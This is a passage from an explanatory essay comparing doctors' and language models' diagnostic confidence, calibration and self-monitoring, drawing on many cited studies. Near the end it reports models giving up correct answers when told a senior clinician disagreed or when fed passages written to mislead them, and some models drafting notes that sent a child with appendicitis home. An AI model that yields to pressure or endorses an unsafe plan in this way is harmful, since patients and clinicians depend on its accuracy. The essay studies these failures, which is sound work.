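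All of Friedman's cases were difficult, so the study couldn't show whether confidence falls as cases get harder. *Bold and Wrong* describes an experiment by Meyer and colleagues, published in 2013, that varied the difficulty. They gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10.

| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
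|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (0–10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

The internists' accuracy was nearly 50 percentage points lower on the harder cases than on the easier ones, but their confidence was less than one point out of ten lower. If a rating of 7.2 means 72% sure, they were overconfident by 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. These gaps are rough because the internists may not have used the scale as a probability, but it is hard to think of a sensible reading of the scale that would make both ratings accurate.

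The experiment may exaggerate how poorly doctors' confidence usually tracks their accuracy, because it included only two hard cases and almost nobody solved them. The result is still plausible, because a hard case often looks like an ordinary case of something else. A doctor who mistakes shingles pain for a pulled muscle may have seen symptoms that fit a pulled muscle well, and so have no reason to feel unsure. That confidence can also make the mistake harder to correct, since the more confident internists asked for fewer additional tests.

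Later studies mostly agree. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10 across seven cases, while accuracy ranged from 35% to 70%. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, doctors' median confidence was 8 out of 10 both on the 60 cases they solved and on the 51 they got wrong. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports that internal medicine residents wanted to consult extra resources on 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

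*Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* is somewhat more encouraging. When dermatologists, residents and students took longer over a picture, they were less often right and also less confident, so their confidence seems to have tracked their accuracy to some extent. The students were the most overconfident, as they were right much less often than the other groups but were not much less confident. Friedman's students, by contrast, were the most aware of their limits, perhaps because a four-page account of a baffling patient looks harder to a beginner than a photograph of a mole.

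### Why missing feedback matters

Doctors can learn how often they are wrong only if they find out what happened to their patients. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 20 of every 100 patients, and five of those 20 come back. The other 15 recover anyway, go elsewhere or get the right diagnosis from someone who never tells the first doctor. The doctor hears of five mistakes in 100 patients and may reasonably conclude that their accuracy is 95%, when it is 80%. Seeing more patients without learning what happened to them would make the doctor more confident in the wrong figure.

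The review *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine* attributes overconfidence partly to doctors themselves and partly to the system they work in. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, add that people often take a lack of feedback as a sign that they were right.

Staal and colleagues tested what happens when interns do get feedback. They randomly assigned 125 interns to three groups, and 116 finished the study. Everyone diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. After each one, the first group got no feedback, the second learned whether their answer was right, and the third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation. The interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

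| Earlier feedback | Correct on new X-rays | Average confidence (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 6.4 |

The interns without feedback were overconfident by about eight points, while those who received feedback were not overconfident on average. Most of that difference came from higher accuracy, because feedback raised confidence as well. The interns may have become better at reading X-rays without learning much about their own limits, and Staal and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether this is what happened.

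They also measured how closely the interns' average confidence was related to their average accuracy. Feedback strengthened this relationship on easy X-rays but not on hard ones, where it stayed close to zero. The test contained only two hard X-rays, so the second result is weak. If it holds up, better follow-up of patients would help doctors judge their own accuracy mainly on easy cases, where they need that help least.

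### Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest way to find out a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) did this with six models from 2024 and 2025 in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. The researchers then showed the model its own answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100.

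| Model | Correct | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The most accurate models were not always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy and fifth in calibration. Within the GPT-5 family, the full-size model did better than the two smaller ones on both measures. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025), which compared 48 models, also found that the gap between confidence and accuracy was generally smaller for larger models, as well as for newer ones, although average confidence across all the models exceeded average accuracy.

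The calibration errors in Boie's table look small beside Meyer's gap of 58 points, but the questions were easy for these models. A model that is right 89% of the time could give 95% confidence for every answer and have an ECE of 0.06, as good as the best result in the table, even though its confidence scores would not show which answers were wrong. Boie and colleagues reported only accuracy and ECE as summary measures, so their main results don't show how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

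Calibration also varied by specialty, from an average ECE of 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error, because chance moves the score on 100 questions by a few points, so the figure for skin disease may be close to the best this test can measure. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is always right has an ECE of 0.10, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to suggest that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong.

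In Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models explained radiology reports to simulated patients and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers found 131 answers with clinically serious errors. Grok 4 had rated its confidence at 8 or higher for all of its answers with such errors, GPT-4o mini for 94% of its own, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 62%.

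The result matters for safety because a patient who reads such an answer gets no warning. But it is little evidence about whether the models' ratings separate good answers from bad ones unless we also know how they rated their good answers. If Grok gave most of its good answers a 10 and its serious errors an 8, a reader who knew this could still use the ratings to spot likely errors. The result also may not apply to diagnosis by newer models, because the task was to explain a diagnosis that a radiologist had already written down, and two of the three models date from 2024.

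### Reading the probabilities

A researcher can also measure a model's confidence by the probability it gave its answer, instead of relying on what it writes. A model that answers "C" to a multiple-choice question may have given "C" a probability of 99.9%, or 55% with most of the rest on "A".

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 2,522 questions based on the US medical licensing exam. The models' stated confidence was nearly always above 80%, usually in multiples of five. Its AUC ranged from 0.51, close to chance, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. The AUC for token probabilities was higher in every model, ranging from 0.71 to 0.87, with GPT-4o again the highest.

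For GPT-4o, which got 89% of the questions right, the practical difference is easiest to see per 1,000 questions. About 110 of its answers would be wrong. With the best cut-off for each method, the researchers' figures imply the following:

| Method | Answers sent for checking | Errors among them | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | about 380 | about 80 | about 30 |
| Token probability | about 280 | about 95 | about 15 |

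A user relying on the probabilities would catch more errors with less checking. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same questions they tested it on. The best cut-off for GPT-4o's probabilities was also close to 100%, so a user would have to treat even a slightly lower number as a warning.

The probabilities were still overconfident. For some of the larger models, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probabilities but was worse at identifying mistakes. Those models were a little like B in the example when judged by their probabilities, and a little like A when judged by their stated confidence.

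This method works best when the whole answer is one letter. In a written diagnosis, some tokens may have low probabilities only because there are several ways to phrase the same thing. "Shingles" and "herpes zoster" would split the probability between them even if the model was certain of the disease. Reasoning models create another difficulty, because they have usually written an argument for an answer by the time they state it. The final letter may then have a probability near 100% because it follows from that argument, even if the argument could easily have gone another way. Some companies also don't give users the probabilities, which is why Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini.

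### Repeating the question

Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, as Kim and colleagues did. Software picks each token partly at random, so a model whose probabilities are spread over several diagnoses tends to give different answers across repetitions. This also works with reasoning models, since each repetition includes a new chain of reasoning.

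Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, put 94 multiple-choice cases to four models 20 times each. One of their measures was the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Another also took account of how scattered the remaining answers were:

$$R_H = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 k}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

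where $p_i$ is the share of runs that chose option $i$ and $k$ is the number of options. If a model chooses A in 12 runs and B in 8, the most common answer has 60% of the runs and $R_H$ is about 0.58. If the other eight runs were spread over three options, the share would still be 60% but $R_H$ would fall.

Han and colleagues also combined agreement with stated confidence by multiplying the share of runs that gave an answer by the model's average confidence in it. If the model's confidence averaged 80% across the 12 runs that answered A, the combined score for A is 0.6 × 80 = 48.

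| Model | First answers right | AUC, asked once | AUC, agreement | AUC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The agreement column shows the share of repeated answers that matched the most common one. Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence was nearly useless as a guide to its accuracy, but its agreement was quite informative. Claude's confidence, stated once, was a slightly better guide than its agreement across 20 repetitions. With only 94 cases, each AUC could easily be off by 0.1, so the small differences mean little.

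The combined score also reduced the calibration error, from 0.18 to 0.10 for GPT-5. Some of that improvement is automatic, because multiplying two shares never gives a number higher than either, and lowering an overconfident model's confidence usually brings it closer to its accuracy. Han and colleagues also devised and tested the score on the same cases, and they say it needs checking on new ones.

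Comparing a model's answers across repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. The method is also slow, since twenty runs of GPT-5 took about half an hour per case on average, though the researchers think ten runs would be enough.

### How later training can damage calibration

The first stage of training gives a model a reason to have calibrated probabilities. Suppose that, in texts like the one it is reading, the next word is "shingles" 70% of the time and something else 30% of the time. If the model gives "shingles" the probability $p$, its average penalty in training is

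$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = 0.7$. Any other value costs the model something, so training pushes the probability towards the true frequency.

Later training often rewards complete answers instead. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, shingles is right in 70% of such cases, and a single alternative is right in the others. If the model answers "shingles" with probability $p$, its average reward is

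$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which is highest when $p = 1$. The model does best by always saying "shingles", even though it will be wrong 30% of the time. Training of this kind can make a model more accurate and also make its probabilities worse. It would affect repeated answers in the same way, because a model that always says "shingles" always agrees with itself. If the people who rate its replies prefer ones that sound sure, its stated confidence may suffer too.

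OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were very well calibrated after the first stage of training and noticeably less so after the later stages. Boie and colleagues suggest that differences in later training might explain why some companies' models were better calibrated than others, but they didn't test this. Later training doesn't have to harm calibration, since developers could also reward a model for accurate confidence, for example with the Brier score. But even the first stage calibrates a model only about text. If case reports favour unusual diseases, a model could predict the diagnoses they end with perfectly and still overestimate how often ordinary patients have rare ones.

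### Doctors and models on the same cases

A fair comparison of doctors' and models' confidence needs the same cases, the same confidence scale and a known correct diagnosis, and none of these studies has all three. Comparing Meyer's internists with Boie's models would be unfair to the doctors, because the internists got 6% of their hard cases right and the models got around 90% of their exam questions right. Han's quiz had a human baseline for accuracy, a median of 59% correct, but none for confidence. Kim and colleagues measured only the models' confidence. In McCoy's script concordance study, the reasoning models chose extreme ratings too often, but they were rating the importance of a finding rather than their own chance of being right.

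Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to testing this in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists assessed the records of 216 patients with bleeding around the brain, which can later cut off part of the brain's blood supply. They estimated each patient's risk of this complication on the first, third and fifth days. The model and the specialists ranked patients by risk about equally well, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75 for the model and 0.71 to 0.76 for the specialists. The AUCs don't measure how well their confidence tracked their accuracy.

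The model also produced a confidence rating for each estimate. These ratings averaged about 74% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong, so they were almost useless for spotting errors. The specialists rated their own confidence in three broad bands, but the main results compare only the model's confidence with accuracy.

Yet the model's risk estimates contained useful information about uncertainty. About 30% of the patients with a clear outcome had the complication. Giving every patient a 30% risk would have produced a Brier score of 0.21, and the model did better, at 0.18 to 0.19. Its risk estimates were therefore more informative than its stated confidence in them. The question about confidence may also have been confusing. A model can report high confidence in a 50% risk estimate and still be marked "wrong" about half the time if a researcher converts that estimate to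 a yes or no.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compares how confident dermatologists and AI models were when diagnosing from the same photographs from 318 patients. Three dermatologists had rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini then did the same. Across all the diagnoses they listed, the models' confidence averaged 3.0 to 3.2 and the dermatologists' averaged 2.65.

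The models' confidence in their first choice hardly varied. It averaged 4.1 to 4.2, and most ratings were within half a point of that. It also had almost no correlation with the dermatologists' confidence about the same patient (0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude). Dolphin and Knowles conclude that a clinic can't rely on these models to signal which patients need a human opinion.

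This is the best evidence in this group that models differ from doctors, but nobody knew what the patients had, so the researchers counted a model's diagnosis as right if at least one dermatologist had listed it. They also used the dermatologists' confidence to measure how hard each case was. If that confidence is as insensitive to difficulty as the internists' was in Meyer's experiment, a model could fail to match it without being any worse at judging difficulty. The result shows that the models weren't unsure about the same patients as the dermatologists, but it doesn't show that the dermatologists' uncertainty reflected how hard the cases were.

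The evidence doesn't show that models are more overconfident than doctors overall. Both can be overconfident by a few points or by dozens, depending mostly on how hard the cases are. The pattern across easy and hard cases also looks similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.06 on Boie's questions, where it was 89% accurate, and 0.34 on Han's ultrasound cases, where its first answers were 49% accurate. The prompts and kinds of question differed, but the increase in error is roughly what we would expect if the model's confidence, like the internists', barely fell as its accuracy dropped.

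Doctors and models differ most clearly in how they express doubt. An unsure doctor may slow down, order a test or call a colleague, although the studies of residents and internists suggest that doctors do these things much less reliably than one would hope. A model's answer usually reads as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. Much of the useful information about its uncertainty is in its probabilities and in how much its answers vary when the question is repeated, and someone who asks a chatbot a question once sees neither.

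A hospital could run a model on a few thousand past patients whose diagnoses are known, measure how often the model is right at each level of agreement, and show doctors that figure instead of the model's own. This would correct a model that behaved like B, as long as the new patients resembled the old ones. The hospital would have to repeat the test for every new version of the model. Doing the same for a doctor would take years of careful follow-up, and few doctors ever get a complete enough record of their own mistakes to try.

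## Noticing that a diagnosis does not fit

A confidence rating describes a finished answer, but a case can last for days, which gives the doctor many chances to drop a wrong idea. Self-monitoring means noticing during a case that the current diagnosis may not fit, and reconsidering it. Someone can be good at this and bad at rating their confidence. A doctor who is 90% sure that the man with burning chest pain has pulled a muscle may still think again when he mentions that his shirt hurts his skin, while a doctor who is only 60% sure may never ask about it.

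On the monitoring reading of the objection, experts notice when a diagnosis doesn't fit and models don't. A diagnostician has to notice the finding that doesn't fit, recognize that it counts against the diagnosis, and act on it. Doctors and models can both fail at any of these steps.

### When experts slow down

In *Slowing down when you should* (2007), the surgeon Carol-anne Moulton and her colleagues argued that psychologists had studied experts' fast recognition and slow analysis but had paid less attention to how experts judge when to switch from one to the other. In Moulton's model, experts handle routine work automatically and switch to effortful thinking when a case departs from routine. The article reviews earlier research and presents no new data.

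In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton and Regehr (2010) looked for this switch in surgeons. The team interviewed 28 surgeons and watched five others perform 29 liver, pancreas and bile duct operations, lasting 147 hours in total. Slowing down ranged from stopping altogether to continuing to operate while attending to some small problem. The team also describes "drifting", in which surgeons stayed on automatic when they should have slowed down, and made a mistake or nearly did.

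So experts can make the switch, but the study can't show how reliably they do, because an observer can see when a surgeon stops but usually learns that a surgeon should have stopped only if something goes wrong. Surgery also gives quicker warnings than diagnosis. A cut vessel bleeds at once, but a doctor who is wrong about the man's chest pain may not find out for three days.

### Gut feeling about sick children

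Family doctors sometimes feel that a child is seriously ill without being able to say why. In *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues measured how well this feeling identifies serious illness. Doctors in Flanders assessed 3,890 children with an acute illness. For each child, they recorded their clinical impression, based on the history and examination, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong.

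The doctors' clinical impression was that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill. Six of these children were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had reported a gut feeling that something was wrong for two of the six, and for about 44 of the other 3,363.

A likelihood ratio compares how often a sign occurs in people who have a disease with how often it occurs in people who don't:

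$$\text{LR} = \frac{2/6}{44/3363} \approx 25.5$$

Multiplying the odds of disease before the sign by this ratio gives the odds after it:

$$\frac{6}{3363} \times 25.5 \approx \frac{2}{44}$$

When a doctor had a gut feeling about a child, the estimated chance of serious infection therefore rose from about 0.2% to about 4%. That is enough to justify a second look, although most of the feelings were false alarms and doctors had no such feeling about four of the six children. The ratio is based on only two children, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 7.9 to 82.

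Gut feeling is less clearly a mark of expertise. The odds that a doctor reported a gut feeling after a reassuring assessment fell by about 5% with each year of experience, and experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than those of their juniors. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that senior doctors gradually absorb the cues behind these feelings into their ordinary assessment. One of the strongest triggers was a parent's worry that the illness was unlike any the child had had before. In those cases the parent helped notice that something was unusual, and a model working from a written summary would benefit only if the summary included the parent's worry.

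A larger study in England was less favourable to gut feeling. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with coughs and chest infections. Clinicians reported a gut feeling for 20% of them and were more likely to prescribe those children antibiotics or refer them to hospital. But gut feeling did not predict which children would get worse or go into hospital once the researchers adjusted for other factors linked to those outcomes.

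The two results are compatible. The likelihood ratio of 25.5 covers only gut feelings that went against a reassuring assessment, whereas the English clinicians could also report a gut feeling about a child who was plainly ill. Adjusting for recorded signs such as fast breathing would also remove the part of the feeling's predictive value that came from those signs. If Turnbull and colleagues are right, gut feeling is mostly a summary of what the doctor has already observed, and a model with the same observations would not necessarily be missing anything.

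### When doctors miss the misfit

Mark Graber and colleagues studied 100 diagnostic errors by internists for *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005). They found the cases through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured a patient, and 33 of those patients died. The researchers reviewed the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and lack of knowledge was uncommon.

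That last finding conflicts with Norman's view that missing knowledge explains most errors, but Graber's team knew that every diagnosis was wrong, so hindsight may have influenced their judgments. The sample also left out doctors who stopped early and were right. If doctors stopped early in 60% of all cases, whether or not their diagnosis was correct, premature closure would appear in most reviewed errors without having made any of them more likely. The errors also had nearly six contributing factors each on average, including poor communication and inefficient procedures.

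So the study shows that internists sometimes fail to reconsider a diagnosis, and that this can be fatal, but it can't show how often it happens. A commentary published on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, says typical estimates of the overall diagnostic error rate are 10 to 15%.

The radiologists who missed the gorilla in the lung scans failed at an earlier step. Many looked straight at it without registering it, so they had no chance to weigh it. The gorilla was medically irrelevant, and ignoring irrelevant shapes may be part of a radiologist's skill. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five such studies in radiology, notes that some used unexpected findings that did matter, such as a large breast mass. It also describes how noticing one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to notice another, so a doctor who finds a cracked rib on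 the man's X-ray may stop looking for other problems.

### Questions with no right answer

One way to test whether a model notices a misfit is to give it a question that none of the options answers. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (2025), Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues built such a test, MetaMedQA, from medical exam questions. Some questions were missing the right option, and others had no answer at all, including some about an organ that doesn't exist. The twelve models could say so in either case, but they generally chose an ordinary option and expressed confidence in it. Griot and colleagues concluded that the models lacked metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge and thinking.

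*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with two OpenAI models, a small one from 2025 and the much stronger GPT-5.5.

| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,373 questions answered correctly | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.82 |

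GPT-5.5 did far better on every measure, so the conclusion that models lack this ability is out of date. It still failed to notice about a third of the missing answers and more than 40% of the unanswerable questions.

According to the reanalysis, metacognition is several abilities, and a model can be good at one but poor at another. Two models are weak evidence for that, particularly when one beats the other at everything, but the table contains a hint of it. The small model was better at spotting unanswerable questions than at spotting missing answers, and GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern. If both tasks used a single ability, one would expect the same kind of question to be harder for both models.

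Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, report worse results for some other recent models. They removed the right option from 250 MedQA questions and told the models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. GPT-5.4 chose a wrong option 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did 81% of the time. When the researchers added a prompt that encouraged abstaining, the rates fell to 42% and 65%.

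As in Bedi's swap of right answers, the models may reasonably have chosen the least bad option, especially since the instructions asked for the "best answer". No doctors took either test, so we don't know how many would have abstained.

Handler and colleagues also gave the models 861 free-text health questions. When a question left out important facts but sounded harmless, such as one about recurrent hand tremors, the models gave specific guidance without first asking for more information 73% to 96% of the time. When a question left out important facts but included signs of danger, they did so 5% to 36% of the time. The models thus reacted to danger much more reliably than to missing information. They would probably give the man with chest pain the right warning about his heart, but they might not ask about his shirt.

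### Evidence that arrives in stages

Exam questions test whether a model can reject a set of options, but in practice a diagnosis stops fitting as new facts come in. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, cut 1,035 written cases into pieces and showed them to 11 models one piece at a time. The researchers gave the models the question at the start, told them to wait to answer until they had enough information, and let them revise an answer later.

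Over 55% of the answers came within the first two pieces of the case, and laboratory results were especially likely to prompt an early answer. But the stronger models often corrected themselves. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.5% of the time and its final answers 94.8%, almost the same as when it received the whole case at once (95.5%). Depending on the model, changes from wrong to right were up to 10.6 times as common as changes from right to wrong. Some of the weakest models were less accurate in their final answers than in their first.

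We would expect more changes towards the right answer, since each new piece of the case was true and relevant. Even so, a model that could not revise its first diagnosis would not have gained 18 points. The early answers are also less worrying than they sound. The doctors in the Michigan and McMaster studies also thought of diagnoses within minutes, which is not premature closure as long as they keep checking.

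*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on cases with about 26 findings each, presented one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or give a diagnosis, which ended the case. For every case, the researchers marked the point at which the findings had ruled out nine plausible alternatives to the correct diagnosis.

Most of the models often answered too soon, and letting them reason first made this much worse. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered early in 25% of cases without reasoning and 97% with it, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. The other six models tested both ways answered early in at least 94% of cases when they reasoned. Making models wait in the cases they had answered early raised their accuracy on those cases by 30 to 48 percentage points. The models could therefore have solved many of these cases, but failed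 to identify when they should wait.

Reordering the early findings changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons. Misleading findings biased the models towards a wrong diagnosis even after the models had all the evidence for the right one.

Feng and colleagues set a strict standard. Three other language models had to agree on the point at which only one diagnosis remained, and doctors often act well before that. A doctor who suspected shingles from the man's sensitive skin could reasonably say so before excluding every other cause of chest pain. The nine models all came from Chinese developers, several of them were small, and none was a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Early answers would be less of a problem if the models could take them back, as they could in Fang's test.

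In a third study, the models had to request information themselves. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds, from the first visit to planning long-term treatment. The models obtained about 57% of the available results in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, so they did not see many of the genetic test results.

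Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (66%) were still not fully right in the last round. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, or sticking too closely to a first idea. However, the last round required a more exact diagnosis than the first. A model that named the right broad type of leukaemia throughout, but never the precise subtype, would count as having failed to correct its first diagnosis.

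The differences between models are more informative, because the same standard applied to every model. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its faulty first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These numbers are small, but they make it hard to argue that language models cannot revise a diagnosis. Braitsch and colleagues compare the models' mistakes to those of novice doctors, but they took that comparison from earlier literature and did not give the cases to any doctors.

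### Invented details

A finding may fail to fit because it is false. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 short cases that each contained one invented detail, such as a blood test, a physical sign or a disease that doesn't exist. On average, the models treated the detail as real and elaborated on it 66% of the time. GPT-4o did best at 53%, and a prompt warning it about possible false information reduced that to 23%.

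The improvement suggests that GPT-4o could often tell that something was wrong but did not check by default. The study had no human baseline. A doctor who reads an unfamiliar test name in a colleague's letter might look it up or assume it is new from another specialty. A student who saw it in an exam would almost certainly treat it as real. An average rate is also a poor measure of harm. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would have quite different effects on a clinician who relied on them.

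Patients supply false premises too, usually by assuming they already know what is wrong. Doctors who reviewed answers for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when a user framed a question around lymphoma, for example, a model tended to discuss lymphoma without first asking about the symptoms. GPT-5 corrected some false assumptions, but a reader could easily overlook the correction. In three of ten such answers, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

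### Pressure to change a right answer

A useful model revises its answers when there is good reason to, but not whenever someone objects. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) had five models answer 1,273 MedQA questions and then sent a follow-up message. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, all from 2025.

| Follow-up message | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | MedGemma 27B |
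|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| Reread the question and verify your reasoning | 92.1% | 81.5% | 84.1% |
| A senior clinician prefers another option, which is wrong | 92.0% | 54.0% | 75.3% |
| A passage of "relevant information" that favours a wrong option | 47.8% | 13.5% | 27.6% |

The senior clinician's opinion lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by about 37 points and barely lowered GPT-4.1's. Yielding to authority therefore seems to depend on how a company trained its model, and can't be an inevitable result of predicting text.

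All three did very badly with the added passage. The researchers had used GPT-4.1 itself to write passages that were medically accurate and consistent with the right answer, but made the second most likely option sound plausible. For the man with chest pain, the passage might include the fact that a strained muscle can cause a burning ache in older men, which adds no information about his own case. Claude scored 13.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the passages were steering it towards the wrong option.

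Doctors can be influenced in the same way. The residents who had read a Wikipedia entry about a disease scored 14 points lower on cases that resembled it, while the models in the table lost 45 to 78 points. The comparison is loose, because the residents had read the entry hours earlier and nobody suggested that it applied to the patients. Giving someone information and asking for a second look implies that the information matters, so a fair test would send doctors the same follow-up messages that the models received.

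More recent models can still comply when the user simply asks for something unsafe. In one of Handler's cases, a five-year-old had classic signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 wrote them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Some of the answers that endorsed the plan named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis, so getting the diagnosis right doesn't guarantee that a model will object to a plan that contradicts it. Across 191 queries that doctors had designed to provoke such failures, the five models complied with between 59% and 91%, though these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

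### Finding mistakes in notes and answers

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) asked models to find and correct errors in 3,848 clinical texts, many of which had a planted mistake in the diagnosis, treatment or another part of the case. Two doctors outperformed the models on the same task. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were right 70% of the time about whether a text contained an error. On correcting the errors, the better doctor scored 0.77 and the best model 0.70, on a scale that rewards similarity to a reference correction.

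This is one of the few tests of monitoring with a human baseline, though two doctors are a small sample and the models date from 2024. The 70% may also flatter the models. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) points out that many of these texts come in pairs that differ by one sentence, one with the error and one without. A model that flagged every text would be right half the time and would have detected nothing. The paper therefore counts a pair only if the model judges both texts correctly. If $A$ is the ordinary accuracy on such pairs, the share of pairs with both right must satisfy

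$$2A - 1 \le \text{both right} \le A$$

so an accuracy of 70% could mean anything from 40% to 70% of pairs. The doctors' accuracy has the same ambiguity, and a fair comparison would score them by pairs too.

*MedFabric* (2026) describes a shortcut in related tests. People wrote the true statements and language models wrote the false ones, so a system can tell them apart by style without knowing any medicine.

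Models seem to gain little from rechecking their own answers. When Manczak's team asked models to reread the question and verify their reasoning, GPT-4.1's score fell slightly and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by almost ten points. The residents who reconsidered their exam answers improved slightly, but they chose which answers to reconsider, while the models had to recheck everything. Fang's models, however, corrected many mistakes when given new facts. This may be because a new finding gives a model information that an instruction to check does not.

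A separate program can also check a model's diagnosis. Feng and colleagues built one that stores the findings, asks the model which of them support its diagnosis, verifies those claims and blocks the answer if the support is too weak. It raised accuracy by 12 to 51 points in five models, though they measured the gain on their own test and it may be smaller elsewhere. Such a program may make up for a model's inability to monitor itself, much as a checklist can make up for a doctor's forgetfulness, so an objection to the model alone doesn't necessarily apply to the whole system.

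### Which failures doctors and models share

| Failure | Doctors | Models | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling too early | The most common single cause in 100 reviewed errors | Frequent, especially when the first answer is final | Shared; no human baseline on the same cases |
| Anchoring on a first idea | Recent cases and wrong suggestions mislead residents | Some models rarely recover, others usually do | Shared; no human baseline on the same cases |
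| Missing an anomaly | Most radiologists missed the gorilla | GPT-5 often overlooked the decisive finding when it made an error | Shared; two doctors beat 2024 models at correcting notes |
| Accepting invented findings | Not measured | More than half of cases in 2025, fewer after a warning | Possibly more frequent in models; no human baseline |
| Yielding to pressure | Wrong suggestions sway trainees | Ranges from almost never to very often, depending on the model and the message | Possibly more frequent in some models; no human baseline |
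| Fatigue | Tiredness can weaken attention | No tiredness, but answers can get worse in long conversations | Different in kind |
| Lack of follow-up | Many never learn how a case turned out | A chatbot usually hears nothing unless the patient writes again | Different in kind |

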